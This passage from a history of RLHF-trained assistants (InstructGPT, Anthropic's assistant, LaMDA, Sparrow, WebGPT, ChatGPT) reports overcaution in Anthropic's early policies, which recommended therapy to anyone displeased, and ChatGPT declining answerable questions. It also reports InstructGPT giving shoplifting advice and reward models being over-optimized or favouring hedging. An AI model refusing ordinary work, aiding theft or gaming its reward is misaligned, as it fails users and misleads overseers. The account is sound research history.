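Ouyang and colleagues think that public datasets concentrate on tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The test favored OpenAI's models because it used the same kind of prompts as their training. But labelers had written 89% of the prompts for the supervised model, so its advantage over FLAN and T0 can't be due mainly to data from customers. Prompts from people who were asked to imagine useful requests seem to have covered customers' needs better than a million examples from research datasets.

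### Remaining failures

InstructGPT sometimes accepted false premises in questions. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories and attributed some of them to experts. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that too few training prompts contained false premises for the model to learn to challenge them.

When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody can predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers had told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and they suspected that the reward model had learned to score hedged answers higher in general. In 2019, labelers had similarly rewarded copying because their instructions stressed accuracy. The 2022 labelers were better trained and worked more closely with the researchers, but instructions could still have unintended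 effects.

InstructGPT also had trouble with requests that set several conditions at once, such as one for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It often handled programming questions and other languages well, although over 96% of its training data was in English. Sometimes it followed a request in another language but answered in English. Asked in Swedish for the story about the frog, it wrote one in English that called the frog "the groda", from the Swedish word.

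More seriously, InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions too. Asked about stealing from a grocery store, it gave advice on switching bar codes and bribing employees. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but without that instruction the difference disappeared. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, the largest InstructGPT scored 0.40 on an automatic measure of toxicity, against 0.29 for GPT-3. InstructGPT did not do significantly better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

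This is roughly what the training could be expected to produce, since labelers had put helpfulness first. The team wanted future models to refuse some requests, but foresaw that the risks would vary by application and that a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests.

### The cost of computing

Ouyang and colleagues report the compute used for training in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

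| Training of the 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO with original training text | 60 | 1.6% |

The figures are for single training runs and leave out the reward model and earlier experiments. Ouyang and colleagues write that even with the experiments and data collection, the total cost was a fraction of GPT-3's. They don't give the cost of the labeling, and in the checklist attached to the NeurIPS version of the paper, they confirm that they did not disclose hourly wages or total pay.

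"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" argues that investing in this kind of training was more cost-effective at that point than investing in larger models, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers had. Labelers' preference for the small InstructGPT over a model more than 100 times its size is strong evidence for this. The smaller model would also cost customers less to run, since it needs far less computing for each word.

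OpenAI said that one way to think of the procedure was that it "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. It reasoned that the procedure could teach the model only a limited amount because it used less than 2% of the computing and data of the original training. The success of few-shot prompting supports this view, as does the formula for the ideal policy, which only reweights answers that the starting model could already give. Computing was therefore no great obstacle to applying RLHF for a company that already owned GPT-3, but anyone else would first have had to train a comparable model, and training GPT-3 had taken about 60 times as much computing as the PPO run.

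### Whose preferences the model learned

The method trains a model to satisfy particular people. Ouyang and colleagues list four groups who influenced InstructGPT:

- The labelers wrote the example answers and ranked the models' outputs. They were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.
- The researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases.
- OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and a customer's interests can differ from those of the people who use its product. A company may want its users to spend as much time as possible on its website, for example.
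- OpenAI's employees were the first people on the waiting list for the API, which tilted the early customers toward their own contacts.

The labelers also had to guess from the prompt alone what a customer wanted, without knowing where the answer would appear. To save money, the team usually had only one labeler judge each set of answers, so it could seldom tell careless rankings from real differences of opinion. Where labelers disagreed, training pushed the model toward roughly their average preference. The paper notes that this may be wrong for text that mainly affects a minority group, whose judgments might deserve more weight.

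The tests with other labelers only partly answer these concerns. Reward models lost less than 3 points of accuracy on labelers they had not trained on, so InstructGPT had not just learned a few individuals' habits. But all the labelers came through the same two companies. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) found that people's backgrounds affected how they labeled, using 45,000 judgments on tasks such as rating politeness and offensiveness from 1,484 people chosen to represent the US population by sex, age and race. Agreement among 40 contractors, or between them and others hired in the same way, is therefore weak evidence of what a wider public would prefer.

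Ouyang and colleagues reply that they never claimed to have found the right people to learn from. They aimed to show that the method can fit a model to a specific group for a specific purpose, and they consider it impossible to satisfy everyone at once. They suggest models that different groups could adjust to their own values, but note that these might still affect people outside those groups. This is a reasonable defense of the experiment but a weaker one of the product, because OpenAI had made its instruct models the default for every API customer five weeks before the paper appeared.

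## Assistants at Anthropic, Google and DeepMind, 2021 to 2022

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with prompts from its customers and a team that had worked on the method for years. Anthropic, Google and DeepMind built assistants at about the same time with different staff and base models, and without custom prompts from customers. Their work partly replicated OpenAI's, which suggests that the method's benefits did not depend on something peculiar to OpenAI.

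### How far a prompt can go

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. That December, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways to make a language model "helpful, honest, and harmless" without yet using reinforcement learning. The paper tested seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before.

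The simplest method was a prompt of 4,600 words, containing 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. Two of the researchers wrote it without much planning. To measure its effect, the team wrote about 200 pairs of answers and checked how often each model ranked the better one higher. The prompt improved the results and made performance rise faster with model size. On two programming tests, it lowered the scores of the small models but raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

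A long prompt takes up space in the model's limited input and costs computing every time someone uses the model. Askell and colleagues avoided this with context distillation, which trains the model to behave without the prompt as it would have behaved with it. The loss is

loss = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X))

where C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p is the model being trained. Fine-tuning on the prompt itself would have a different effect. A language model that reads the numbers from 1 to 63 expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list learns that such lists are common, but it has no reason to begin its next text with 64.

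Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, compared the prompted models in about 6,000 head-to-head tests. Larger models did steadily better up to 13 billion parameters, but the 52-billion-parameter model did hardly any better than that. Askell and colleagues doubted that the two largest models were equally capable. They thought the workers, who had simple instructions and a reason to finish quickly, could no longer tell them apart.

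The team then compared imitation with preference modeling, its name for training a reward model on comparisons. On three tasks where quality is a matter of degree, including OpenAI's Reddit summaries, preference modeling did much better, and its lead tended to grow with model size. On six tasks with only right and wrong answers, such as judging whether code passes its tests, the two methods did about equally well. For most requests to an assistant, the quality of an answer is a matter of degree, so comparisons should help most on this kind of task.

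Human comparisons are expensive, so Askell and colleagues also trained their reward models on public data before using the comparisons. The data came from Reddit, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and Wikipedia edits that editors had reversed as vandalism. This first stage noticeably improved large reward models that were then trained on only 500 or 5,000 examples.

### Helpful and harmful conversations

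Anthropic moved on to reinforcement learning in April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used models of the same seven sizes and collected nearly all their data with the largest. Workers chatted with the model about any text-based task. At each turn the model gave two replies, and the worker picked one and continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

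The workers did this in two separate projects. For helpfulness, they asked for advice or help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. Counting the comparisons by the system that wrote the replies gives:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
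|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Same model, with a reward model picking the best of several replies, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 0 |

Anthropic managed its workers much more loosely than OpenAI did. It let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It reviewed the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the early data and kept those who wrote varied and sophisticated conversations, rather than selecting workers by how often they agreed with the researchers. The team guessed that interesting writers would also be good judges. Researchers and workers later agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. The workers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies with web links that did not work.

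The helpfulness and harmlessness data conflicted. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data did much worse than chance on the harmlessness data, because the more helpful reply to someone planning a robbery is usually the more harmful one. Large reward models handled the conflict better. When the team gave the harmlessness data ten times the weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest.

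Anthropic's earlier policies had become far too cautious, recommending therapy to anyone who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to their instructions to workers, who had been told to pick the worse reply at each turn. The data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but few good answers to bad requests, and a model could score well simply by refusing. The researchers wanted the model to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". They reduced the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to have workers choose the best reply in future. OpenAI's team had worried that a model trained to refuse might turn down innocent requests, and Anthropic's early policies did much the same.

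### Training without customers' prompts

Anthropic's recipe was simpler than OpenAI's. Anthropic skipped supervised fine-tuning on answers written by labelers and started the policy from the context-distilled model. It then trained the policy using PPO, with a KL penalty so small (β = 0.001) that the team thought it might be unnecessary, and did not mix in pretraining text.

Anthropic's prompts for PPO included 137,000 from workers' conversations and another 369,000 written by a large language model, which was shown about ten good human examples at a time. Training was about equally efficient on both kinds. OpenAI had relied on customers' prompts at this stage, but a company could evidently get varied prompts without a popular product. However, Anthropic's workers also judged the results, and nobody tested whether paying customers would have been equally satisfied.

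Bai and colleagues tested how far the reward model could be trusted by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one and also scored its answers with the other. The two scores rose together for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign of over-optimization. This test needs no new labels, but it can't detect errors that both reward models share.

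For much of training, reward also rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. When training changes the policy by a small amount ε, reward grows like ε, while the divergence grows like ε² because it starts at its minimum of zero. Reward is therefore proportional to √KL as long as the change stays small. Bai and colleagues suggested that training in this range might be bringing out behavior the model already had rather than teaching it new skills. OpenAI had similarly described its training as unlocking abilities already in GPT-3.

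### A cost for small models, a gain for large ones

Workers preferred the models trained with RLHF to the context-distilled ones, even at sizes far below 52 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues also averaged scores on seven benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense and language. Without worked examples in the prompt, small models scored clearly worse after RLHF, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored better. With worked examples, the two largest did about as well as before. In programming, RLHF also made small models worse and large ones better, although a prompt alone improved the largest model slightly more than RLHF did.

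Bai and colleagues warned against concluding, from results with small models alone, that RLHF makes a model pleasant at the expense of its abilities. They pointed to earlier findings that larger models forget less when they learn something new. However, nearly all the comparisons were between replies by the largest model, and this may have suited large policies better than small ones.

Anthropic's large models improved on benchmarks including HellaSwag, but the largest InstructGPT model lost points on HellaSwag when OpenAI trained it with PPO alone, so size alone cannot guarantee a gain. The two teams used different starting models, training data and test formats, and no experiment shows which of these differences mattered.

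In another test, Anthropic hired professional writers to compose conversations with an ideal assistant. Workers preferred the model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues cautioned that this may not reflect performance on real tasks. The workers also rarely checked facts, so their preferences are a weak test of honesty in particular.

### New models about once a week

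Over the last five weeks or so of data collection, Bai and colleagues tried to keep their reward models up to date with the improving policies, as follows:

1. They trained the best policy they could and put it in the chat interface.
2. Workers compared its replies. Several versions of the policy ran at once, because a single trained policy tends to give similar answers.
3. The team added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models on all of them.
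4. It trained new policies against these reward models and began again, roughly once a week.

Each round trained new models instead of adjusting one mid-run, so what the paper calls "online" training was batched collection with an unusually short cycle.

The resulting models were clearly better than the earlier ones, but they had also been trained on about 20% more data and with improved settings. The team therefore compared two policies with 52 billion parameters, both trained only for helpfulness and with all other settings equal. One was trained on the 44,000 comparisons of the context-distilled model's replies, and the other on the same number, about 15,000 from each of the three sources in the table above. Workers clearly preferred the policy trained on all three sources.

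This is good evidence that comparisons of better answers are more useful than the same number of comparisons of poorer ones. It is weaker evidence that the weekly schedule helped, because only a third of the mixed data came from the weekly rounds. Another third came from the best-of-16 system, which needed no weekly updates. Bai and colleagues also thought their workers had probably improved over the project, so the later labels may have been better for reasons unrelated to the models.

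The later comparisons were harder to learn from, because the difference between two replies shrinks as both get better. The final reward model predicted 74% of choices between the context-distilled model's replies, 70% between the best-of-16 system's and 67% between the weekly models'.

For harmlessness, Anthropic soon looked for a substitute for human labels. *Constitutional AI* (2022), published that December, used feedback written by an AI model.

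### LaMDA: human ratings without reinforcement learning

Google's assistant came out of a different line of research. In January 2022, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a family of conversation models. The largest had 137 billion parameters and took 3.55 × 10²³ operations to pretrain, slightly more than GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³. It followed Meena, an earlier Google chatbot about one-fiftieth its size.

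People rated single replies instead of comparing them. The team collected three main sets of conversations:

- Quality: 6,400 conversations, in which five workers judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting.
- Safety: 8,000 conversations, in which three workers judged each reply against a list of rules. Some of the people chatting with the model had deliberately tried to make it break them.
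- Accuracy: 4,000 conversations, in which workers looked up the model's claims and rewrote its replies to match what they found, plus 1,000 in which they marked such searches and corrections as right or wrong.

The paper reports 121,000 turns in the quality set in one place and 61,000 in another, probably because one figure counts both speakers' turns and the other only the model's. All participants in the safety work lived in the United States. Google employees and other volunteers held some of the conversations, and a pool of 116 people labeled the replies.

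LaMDA learned to predict these ratings as well as to write. To answer a user, it writes several candidate replies, discards those with a low predicted safety rating, and ranks the rest by

3 · P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the predicted chance of a "yes" from the workers. The system sends the highest-ranked reply. The team also used the predicted ratings to select 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million in the pretraining data, and trained the model to imitate them. This is close to the best-of-N method that OpenAI had tested on summaries, with a learned predictor of human judgment but no reinforcement learning.

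LaMDA learned to check factual claims with a search system, a calculator and a translator before replying. In one published example, its draft contained the false claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Joan Miró, who was active long before her first solo exhibitions. After two searches, the model replaced this with a true statement about her earlier work in Japanese flower arranging.

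Tuning on human ratings improved the model on every measure Thoppilan and colleagues used. Workers found 92.3% of the tuned model's replies sensible, a level that the team thought might otherwise require a model several orders of magnitude larger. Known sources supported 73.2% of the replies that made factual claims. Increasing the model's size alone did little for safety, presumably because the pretraining text contained both safe and unsafe examples. In a test where the model played the role of Mount Everest for educational purposes, workers found 65% of the tuned model's messages helpful, compared with 18% for the base model.

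LaMDA's replies scored higher than crowdworkers' on interestingness, but the team pointed out that the workers had little training and no incentive to be interesting. LaMDA remained well below them on safety and factual support.

### Sparrow: rules and evidence

DeepMind published Sparrow in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) started from Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model. They tried two ways of making human judgments more precise.

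First, they divided good behavior into 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice" and a ban on pretending to have a body. A worker received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and reported whether it had. In a separate experiment, two people judging the same conversations agreed more often about specific rules than about whether anything harmful had happened, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53 for specific rules and 0.37 for general harm (0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Models also learned to detect violations from fewer examples when they judged one rule at a time.

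Second, Sparrow could search Google and show workers a passage supporting its answer. They could then check a claim against the passage instead of researching it themselves, which Anthropic's workers had rarely done.

The preference data consisted of about 73,000 comparisons, of which about 23,000 came from GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system that answered single questions with quotations. The team also collected 14,576 conversations for the rules. Its workers were native English speakers in the United Kingdom with at least an undergraduate degree. They completed a tutorial, and DeepMind used preference data only from those who passed at least 75% of its comprehension checks. They still agreed on the best of three answers only 67% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

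Sparrow had separate reward models for preferences and rules. It was trained on their combined score with A2C, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for the Atari agents in 2017. Some training conversations were self-play, in which Sparrow wrote both sides, sometimes starting from hostile questions written by another language model. When it answered a real user, it wrote eight candidates, four with search results and four without, and returned the one the reward models scored highest.

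Workers judged 78% of the answers that DeepMind's Sparrow gave with evidence to be plausible and supported by it. When they tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. Training on preferences alone had made workers like the model's answers more, but had also made it more likely to break rules, the same conflict that Anthropic had found.

Reinforcement learning contributed less to some of these results than the design might suggest. The table shows how often workers judged an answer plausible and supported, both when it was chosen from eight candidates and when it wasn't.

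| Model | One candidate | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla with a prompt | 70% | 71% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 57% | 76% |
| After reinforcement learning | 68%, from two candidates | 78% |

The margins of error are 2 to 4 points, so the gap between 76% and 78% could be due to chance. Reinforcement learning had a clearer benefit in the overall evaluation, where the model trained with it and choosing among eight candidate answers best combined giving answers people preferred with resisting provocation.

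Sparrow improved little on some rules, including those on medical advice, legal advice and stereotypes. Glaese and colleagues suggested several reasons: search results could make a forbidden answer look convincing, the team had collected less data on upsetting topics to protect its workers, and many of the people who compared answers had never seen the rules. On tests of social bias, training made the model somewhat more likely to rely on stereotypes, mainly because it became less likely to say that it didn't know. Checking answers one by one would not reveal this tendency, because it can appear even when no single answer breaks a rule.

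### How independent the laboratories were

The table sets the four assistants side by side, in order of publication.

| | LaMDA | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper published | January 2022 | March 2022 | April 2022 | September 2022 |
| Parameters in largest model | 137 billion | 175 billion | 52 billion | 70 billion |
| Main human data | 19,400 conversations with ratings or corrections | 12,700 prompts with example answers, 33,200 with rankings | 162,000 comparisons | 73,000 comparisons, 14,600 conversations about rules |
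| Reinforcement learning | None | PPO | PPO | A2C |

Four groups published general conversational or instruction-following models within nine months, although the basic method had been public for years. Each had a base model of at least 52 billion parameters. Their training algorithms differed, and their labeling ranged from OpenAI's close supervision to Anthropic's light checks. This is roughly what one would expect if a large base model was the last thing needed, since several laboratories would then succeed soon after they had one, using somewhat different methods.

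These four discoveries were closely linked, because researchers moved between the labs. Eight people co-wrote the GPT-3 paper and both Anthropic papers. Two of them, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, had worked on the Atari agents of 2017 and the GPT-2 experiments of 2019. Geoffrey Irving, who also worked on the 2019 experiments, was one of Sparrow's three supervisors at DeepMind. Jan Leike moved the other way, working on the Atari agents at DeepMind and then on InstructGPT at OpenAI. These people took with them practical knowledge that papers often leave out, such as which settings make training unstable.

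The groups also read one another's work. Bai and colleagues followed the training procedure of OpenAI's 2020 summarization paper and used its published comparisons in some of their tests. Glaese and colleagues built on both that paper and Anthropic's, and thanked Deep Ganguli of Anthropic for comments on their draft. The papers may have appeared close together partly because all the groups had seen the 2020 paper succeed. OpenAI's customers had also been using an early instruct model since January 2021, which may have encouraged competitors.

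The main changes between 2019 and 2022 were the larger models available and the evidence from work on summaries that careful feedback works. Publication alone does not explain the assistants well, since the papers of 2017 and 2019 were also public and no laboratory turned them into a general assistant at the time.

LaMDA is the most informative case because its team had the fewest ties to the earlier RLHF work. Its team also found that a modest amount of human judgment greatly improved a large model, but did so without using reinforcement learning. This suggests that all these assistants needed a strong base model and people's judgments of its outputs, and that the choice of algorithm mattered less.

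### Reasons for holding back

None of the three laboratories opened its assistant to the public when it published the research. Thoppilan and colleagues called LaMDA "just a recipe" that might eventually lead to production-ready versions. They warned that it could still make false or inappropriate statements, that their safety rules reflected American society, and that people might use such systems to impersonate or manipulate others. DeepMind's team wrote that Sparrow's rules would need "substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage".

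Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons for other researchers to use, but not the assistant. Bai and colleagues argued that training with human feedback makes a model easier to deploy, and saw little reason to deploy one without it. The company later said that it had trained the first version of its assistant Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it.

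## From InstructGPT to ChatGPT, January to November 2022

By the spring of 2022, OpenAI, like Anthropic, had most of what it needed to build an assistant. It had published the InstructGPT paper and finished training a stronger base model. But it didn't release ChatGPT until 30 November, 307 days after it made the instruct models the default on its API.

OpenAI described ChatGPT in a blog post but did not write a paper about it. Most other details come from interviews that its builders gave between 2023 and 2025, and their memories differ. The final push to release took ten days according to Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, in Lenny Rachitsky's *Inside ChatGPT* (2025), but two weeks according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). The accounts also differ on when the project began and how much its first testers liked it.

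### The GPT-3.5 models

ChatGPT started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which, according to OpenAI, finished training in early 2022. The launch post does not give the month or the model's size. AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI had trained the series on a blend of text and code from before the fourth quarter of 2021. OpenAI had not announced GPT-3.5 before ChatGPT's launch, and one news report the next day was headlined *While anticipation builds for GPT-4, OpenAI quietly releases GPT-3.5*.

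John Schulman, the OpenAI cofounder who led the work on ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2024 that the model was good at both language and code, and that his team soon noticed how well it could help programmers. It is unclear whether the code in its training also made it better at reasoning in ordinary language. Schulman knew of no public experiments on the question, and thought it hard to study because nobody can afford to pretrain many large models just to compare them.

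### Instruct models trained without reinforcement learning

API customers had unknowingly used GPT-3.5 for months under the name text-davinci-002. Turley told Rachitsky that the model had been in the API for at least six months before ChatGPT. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, recalled that it had been there for almost a year (Heaven, 2023, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, MIT Technology Review). If Leike is right, OpenAI must have started selling access to the model almost as soon as it finished training.

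OpenAI later published a "Model index for researchers" that lists how it trained each of these models. The company has since taken the page down, but an archived copy survives. The table combines information from the index, the InstructGPT paper and the ChatGPT launch post.

| Model | Base model | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, as described in the paper | GPT-3 | Example answers, then PPO |
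| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | Example answers, then PPO |
| ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | Example conversations and answers, then PPO |

FeedME is a form of supervised fine-tuning. It isn't RLHF, because it uses neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. Labelers grade the model's answers for overall quality, and the model then learns to imitate the ones that received 7 out of 7, along with examples that people wrote. The grades only determine which answers are kept, so an answer graded 6 is dropped just like one graded 1, and the model never learns how the two differ. Google had similarly trained LaMDA to imitate conversation turns with high predicted ratings.

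This caused much confusion because OpenAI used the name InstructGPT for both the PPO models in its paper and the models it sold. Readers could easily assume that customers were using the PPO models. Anyone who tested text-davinci-002 to learn what RLHF does to a language model was testing a model trained without RLHF.

Because the change of base model was hidden, someone who found text-davinci-002 better than text-davinci-001 might have credited better fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning method was the same. MIT Technology Review mistakenly described the InstructGPT of January 2022 as a version of GPT-3.5, when it was a version of GPT-3. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 looks like a better test of PPO, though the data probably changed as well, since OpenAI generally trained each model on the best data it had at the time. The company's later documentation describes the abilities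 of these two models as similar.

OpenAI did not explain why it sold FeedME models for most of the year after its paper had reported such good results with PPO. Schulman told Patel that the company released an instruct model trained with reinforcement learning only "a little before ChatGPT". According to the index, customers could not try a PPO-trained model until shortly before the general public could. Until then, the API had offered a strong base model with simpler fine-tuning, which weakens the idea that RLHF had been available there since January and lacked only a better interface.

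### WebGPT and its browser

ChatGPT's dialogue training grew out of a different project, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, December 2021), which trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. The questions came mostly from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations and expect a paragraph or more in reply.

GPT-3 cannot see a web page the way a person does, so the team built a browser that works entirely in text:

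1. The model receives the question, part of the current page and a short summary of what it has done so far.
2. It replies with one command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage.
3. The browser carries out the command and gives the model an updated summary, which is the model's only memory of earlier steps.
4. When the model stops browsing or reaches a limit, it writes an answer from the passages it has quoted.

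The quotations also gave labelers something to check each claim against, an idea that DeepMind later used in Sparrow.

People first used the browser to answer about 6,000 questions, and the model learned to imitate them. Labelers then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. The team trained its final reward models on about 16,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for evaluation.

The best system had 175 billion parameters and wrote 64 answers to each question, from which the reward model picked one. Labelers preferred its answers to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit test, Nakano and colleagues removed the citations, hired new contractors and gave them only brief instructions, so that the researchers' own detailed criteria would not decide the result. They still considered the comparison with demonstrators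 more meaningful, since Reddit users often put little effort into their answers and the difference in style could reveal which answer was the model's.

On TruthfulQA, 75% of the system's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. These scores were higher than GPT-3's but lower than people's.

Reinforcement learning was of limited use in this project. The best-of-64 version of the model beat the version trained only by imitation in 68% of comparisons, while a version trained with PPO beat it in 58%. On the Bradley-Terry scale these are gains of about 0.75 and 0.32 points, so choosing among 64 answers helped more than twice as much as PPO. Adding PPO to best-of-64 brought no significant benefit. Nakano and colleagues suggest that many attempts help because web searches are unpredictable, and the model can visit a large number of sites and decide afterward which were useful.

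Making 64 attempts at each question gave WebGPT good results in an experiment but would have made a product expensive. Each attempt could include up to 100 browsing actions, so a single answer might need as many as 6,400. OpenAI called WebGPT a prototype and noted that it had trouble with unfamiliar types of questions.

### From answers to conversations

WebGPT answered one question at a time. According to Schulman, it was clear after the first version that the next should hold a conversation, because people want to ask follow-up questions and an ambiguous question may need clarifying. Google's Meena and LaMDA could already converse, but Schulman saw them as suited mainly to entertainment, such as playing a character. His team wanted a chatbot that could help with practical work.

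OpenAI built the new assistant on GPT-3.5 and worked on it for most of 2022. The assistant could browse the web at first, but the team later gave browsing less attention because the model already knew so much. ChatGPT therefore launched without browsing, the feature that had started the project. Nine of WebGPT's 18 authors appear in the launch post's acknowledgments, as do Long Ouyang, Ryan Lowe and other members of the InstructGPT team.

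The new training data consisted of whole conversations. OpenAI's launch post describes the procedure as follows:

1. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. They could look at suggestions from a model while composing their replies.
2. OpenAI converted its InstructGPT data into dialogue form, mixed it with the new conversations and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on both.
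3. Trainers chatted with the resulting model. OpenAI then selected some of the model's messages at random, generated alternatives to them, and had trainers rank the versions.
4. OpenAI used a reward model and PPO as it had for InstructGPT, and repeated the process several times.

The post does not give the number of trainers, conversations, rankings or rounds, so readers cannot tell whether ChatGPT needed more human data than the 33,000 ranked prompts used for InstructGPT.

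Schulman thought that having labelers write both sides of a conversation made their task much clearer. For the instruct models, they had in effect been asked to complete a text in a helpful way, and it isn't obvious what that means if the text is half a story or a list. But people already have some idea of how a helpful robot should talk. He thought this gave the model a more coherent personality and more reliably sensible behavior. If so, the labels improved partly because OpenAI chose a task that people understood, without any change in who did the labeling. OpenAI has not published agreement rates for the two tasks, which would show whether labelers found dialogue easier to judge.

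Training on example answers alone had another weakness, which OpenAI explained in the launch post's list of limitations. The right answer for a model depends on what it has learned, but trainers write answers from their own knowledge. If a trainer correctly names the architect of an obscure building and the model has never learned the name, imitating the answer teaches the model to produce confident names without any basis. If the trainer admits not knowing but the model has learned the name, imitation teaches the model to withhold it.

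Ranking the model's own answers can reduce this problem, since a trainer can mark down an invented name if they notice that it is invented. OpenAI wrote that reinforcement learning had no "source of truth", and that making the model more cautious led it to decline questions it could have answered correctly.

Schulman believed that several rounds of feedback on the model's own output were necessary. He told Patel that an outside company with permission to fine-tune GPT-3.5 could have made something fairly close to ChatGPT, but not with one round of training on human-written answers. He thought the company could have done without reinforcement learning, including PPO, the algorithm he invented, by repeatedly having people edit the model's answers and training it on the corrected versions.

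ChatGPT became known for the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI", and the launch post lists overuse of it as a fault. Leike told Heaven that nobody had deliberately put the phrase in, but raters had ranked such answers highly. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, thought the raters had gone beyond their list of criteria and begun to reward what they considered good practice, such as not pretending to be human.

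### GPT-4 and the search for a product

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to Schulman. OpenAI first fine-tuned it with its instruct methods, because it sold instruct models. The results were sometimes amazing, but the model also made things up and occasionally produced what Schulman called "pretty unhinged" answers. It wasn't ready for release, but it drew attention away from the chat project, which Schulman said people "forgot about" for a while.

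At about the same time, OpenAI decided to make a product for consumers. Turley gave Rachitsky two reasons, both involving the API. Any change to a model could break the applications that customers had built on it, so OpenAI could not experiment quickly. And although the API had supplied the prompts for InstructGPT, feedback reached OpenAI secondhand, because users complained to developers, who then complained to OpenAI.

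Volunteers at an OpenAI hackathon built prototypes with GPT-4. One prototype joined meetings and was meant to eventually help run them, and another helped with programming. When the team tested these tools, people kept trying to use them for other things. After a couple of months, the team gave up on specialized products and decided to release something open-ended.

Turley and Schulman mostly describe different parts of the work on ChatGPT, so Turley's account can make it sound like a project of a few weeks and Schulman's like a project of a year. Turley joined in to make a product, and the website and the decision to release it came late. He too said that research on the chat model had gone on in the background for much longer.

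OpenAI also gave the chatbot to friends and family. Schulman remembered 30 or 40 testers when he spoke to Kara Manke of UC Berkeley, while The Verge puts the number at about 50. Turley emailed every tester daily. About 10% of them used the chatbot every day, including two startup founders who talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

Schulman told Manke that the testers "basically liked it, but no one really raved about it." Liam Fedus, another researcher on the project, told Heaven that the test had made the team confident that people might really enjoy the product. Both accounts may be accurate, but Fedus was speaking after ChatGPT had become famous. The Verge reports that the team saw the daily users as a promising sign only later. At the time, five regular users out of 50 could equally have looked like failure, especially as the testers were friends of the staff.

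### The decision to launch

OpenAI had good reasons to expect little from ChatGPT. Chatbots had a poor record, and the team regarded them as an unfashionable area of machine learning. OpenAI had shown one at Microsoft's Build conference earlier in 2022 and attracted almost no interest. Shortly before ChatGPT's launch, Meta withdrew its science bot Galactica after it generated false research. GPT-4 was also on the way, so OpenAI could have waited for a better model.

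Some of the team wanted to make ChatGPT a tool for meetings, writing or programming, but Schulman argued for keeping it general. He and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pushed for an early release, and The Verge's sources say that Schulman cast the deciding vote. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, which marks ChatGPT's third anniversary, gives Altman the larger role. It reports that some employees worried the company was rushing out an unfinished product, but that Altman went ahead because he hoped to beat a competitor and see how ordinary people would use the technology. Both accounts could be true if Schulman made the case for releasing this particular model and Altman approved it, though neither account states this.

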